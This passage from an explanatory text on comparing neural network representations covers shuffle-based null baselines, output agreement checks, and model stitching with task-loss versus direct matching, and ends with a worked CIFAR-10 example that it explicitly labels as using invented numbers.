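Shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. A corrupted dataset may contain five versions of each photograph, which are not independent samples, so the researcher should move all five together. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) addresses a similar problem in brain recordings divided into consecutive time windows. It shifts one whole sequence relative to the other, wrapping the end around to the beginning, so that neighbouring windows stay together.

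A researcher can also shuffle images only within categories, exchanging frogs with frogs and ships with ships. The shuffled data then keep the categories that both networks have learned, so a score above this null shows that the networks also represent individual images similarly.

Shuffling cannot show that the agreement was learned, because it also destroys agreement that comes only from pixel similarities. Even random networks can therefore score above the null on photographs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found calibrated scores of zero for unrelated random networks, but their inputs were Gaussian noise, which lacks the structure of photographs. Deconfounding addresses the separate question of whether the agreement was learned.

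### Checking behaviour with outputs and stitching

The benchmark *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tests similarity measures against how much two models differ in accuracy and how much their outputs differ for each input. The output comparison is more detailed, because two models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes. It also requires no correct answers, so researchers can use it on a domain where none of the classifier's labels apply. However, models with the same representations can produce different outputs if their final classifiers differ.

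Model stitching, which Brown and colleagues used on their BERT models, is another check. They passed activations unchanged from one model to the other, but researchers usually convert the source network's activations with a simple map before passing them to the remaining layers of the receiver. Both networks stay fixed. The map is usually affine, meaning a linear transformation plus a constant, and there are two common ways to fit it:

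- Task loss matching trains the map so that the combined network gives correct answers.
- Direct matching makes the converted activations as close as possible to the receiver's own activations for the same inputs. This is a least-squares problem and needs no labels.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compared the two methods on ten ResNets and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. Any reasonable measure should find that a layer is more similar to itself than to other layers in the same network, and ideally that its closest match in another training run is the corresponding layer. The table shows how often each method did so. For the stitching methods, similarity is the accuracy of the combined network.

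| Method | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Corresponding layer, ResNet | Corresponding layer, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Task loss matching often rated a distant layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the receiver's normal activations from out-of-distribution ones. In most cases, the detectors separated the activations produced by task loss matching almost completely from normal ones, yet the combined network was usually still accurate. The map apparently produced unusual activations that led the receiver to the right answer, even though the test images were ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

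With direct matching, the combined network was accurate only when the detector classified its activations as normal. Direct matching is therefore better evidence than task loss matching that two representations are interchangeable, although it rarely identified corresponding layers in transformers. Task loss matching is still useful for showing that two representations are incompatible. If even a map trained for accuracy can't make the combined network accurate, the receiver probably can't use the source's representation.

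A researcher can fit a direct-matching map on clean images and test it on shifted ones. If the map fails, it may be poorly determined in directions that hardly vary on clean images, as with the rotations of Saha and colleagues. Refitting it on shifted images not used in the test helps distinguish this problem from a real incompatibility between the models.

### A worked example with invented numbers

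All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher has two CIFAR-10 classifiers, A and B, with the same architecture. Only B's training images included noisy ones. The researcher claims that this training changed the last hidden layer more than a new random seed would, and that the difference also appears on noisy photographs and tissue images.

The researcher trains each classifier five times, which gives 10 pairs of A networks and 25 pairs with one A and one B network. The tissue collection has only 1,000 images, so the researcher uses 1,000 from every dataset. The claim is about one layer specified in advance, so the researcher does not select a best match. The table shows average bias-corrected CKA scores, first with all images and then without the ten with the largest activations across the networks.

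| Probe data (invented scores) | A with A | A with B | A with A, ten removed | A with B, ten removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Mild noise | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Severe noise | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Tissue images | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The researcher shuffles each dataset separately. The thresholds are about 0.003 for the photographs and 0.01 for the tissue images, where a shuffle occasionally pairs two dominant images. All the real scores are far above these thresholds.

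Severe noise lowers the similarity between A and B by 0.26, but it lowers the similarity between two runs of A by the same amount. Reporting only the first drop would therefore be misleading. Two runs of A are still more similar to each other than A is to B.

On 1,000 tissue images, all the networks at first look similar, and the ranking almost disappears. The high similarity scores come mainly from ten images with large dark spots, to which every network reacts strongly. When these ten are removed, A networks are again clearly closer to each other than to B networks. Removing ten random images instead changes no score by more than 0.01.

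The researcher then compares the networks' answers. For tissue images, the only available measure is how often two networks choose the same label.

| Probe data (invented results) | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Same answer, A with A | Same answer, A with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 95% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Mild noise | 84% | 92% | 85% | 84% |
| Severe noise | 58% | 79% | 66% | 60% |
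| Tissue images | n/a | n/a | 52% | 33% |

The answers are consistent with the ranking on all four datasets. On tissue images, they agree better with the scores calculated after the ten images were removed, since ten images can barely change a percentage calculated from 1,000. But the similarity scores don't reflect B's accuracy advantage. It grows from 0 percentage points on clean photographs to 21 on severely noisy ones, while the difference between the A–A and A–B scores is 0.08 on both.

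Stitching helps locate that advantage. The researcher fits a direct-matching map from A's last hidden layer to B's on clean training images and adds B's output layer. The combined network classifies 94% of clean photographs correctly but only 59% of severely noisy ones. Refitting the map on separate noisy images raises accuracy on the noisy photographs to 61%, and training it on the task loss with labelled noisy images raises it to 65%. B itself classifies 79% of them correctly, so its robustness must come mainly from the layers before the output layer.

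On all four datasets, training on noisy images changed the last hidden layer more than changing the random seed did, though on tissue images this became clear only after removing ten extreme inputs. The tissue results don't show which network would be more accurate after retraining to diagnose tissue, because neither network has learned that task.
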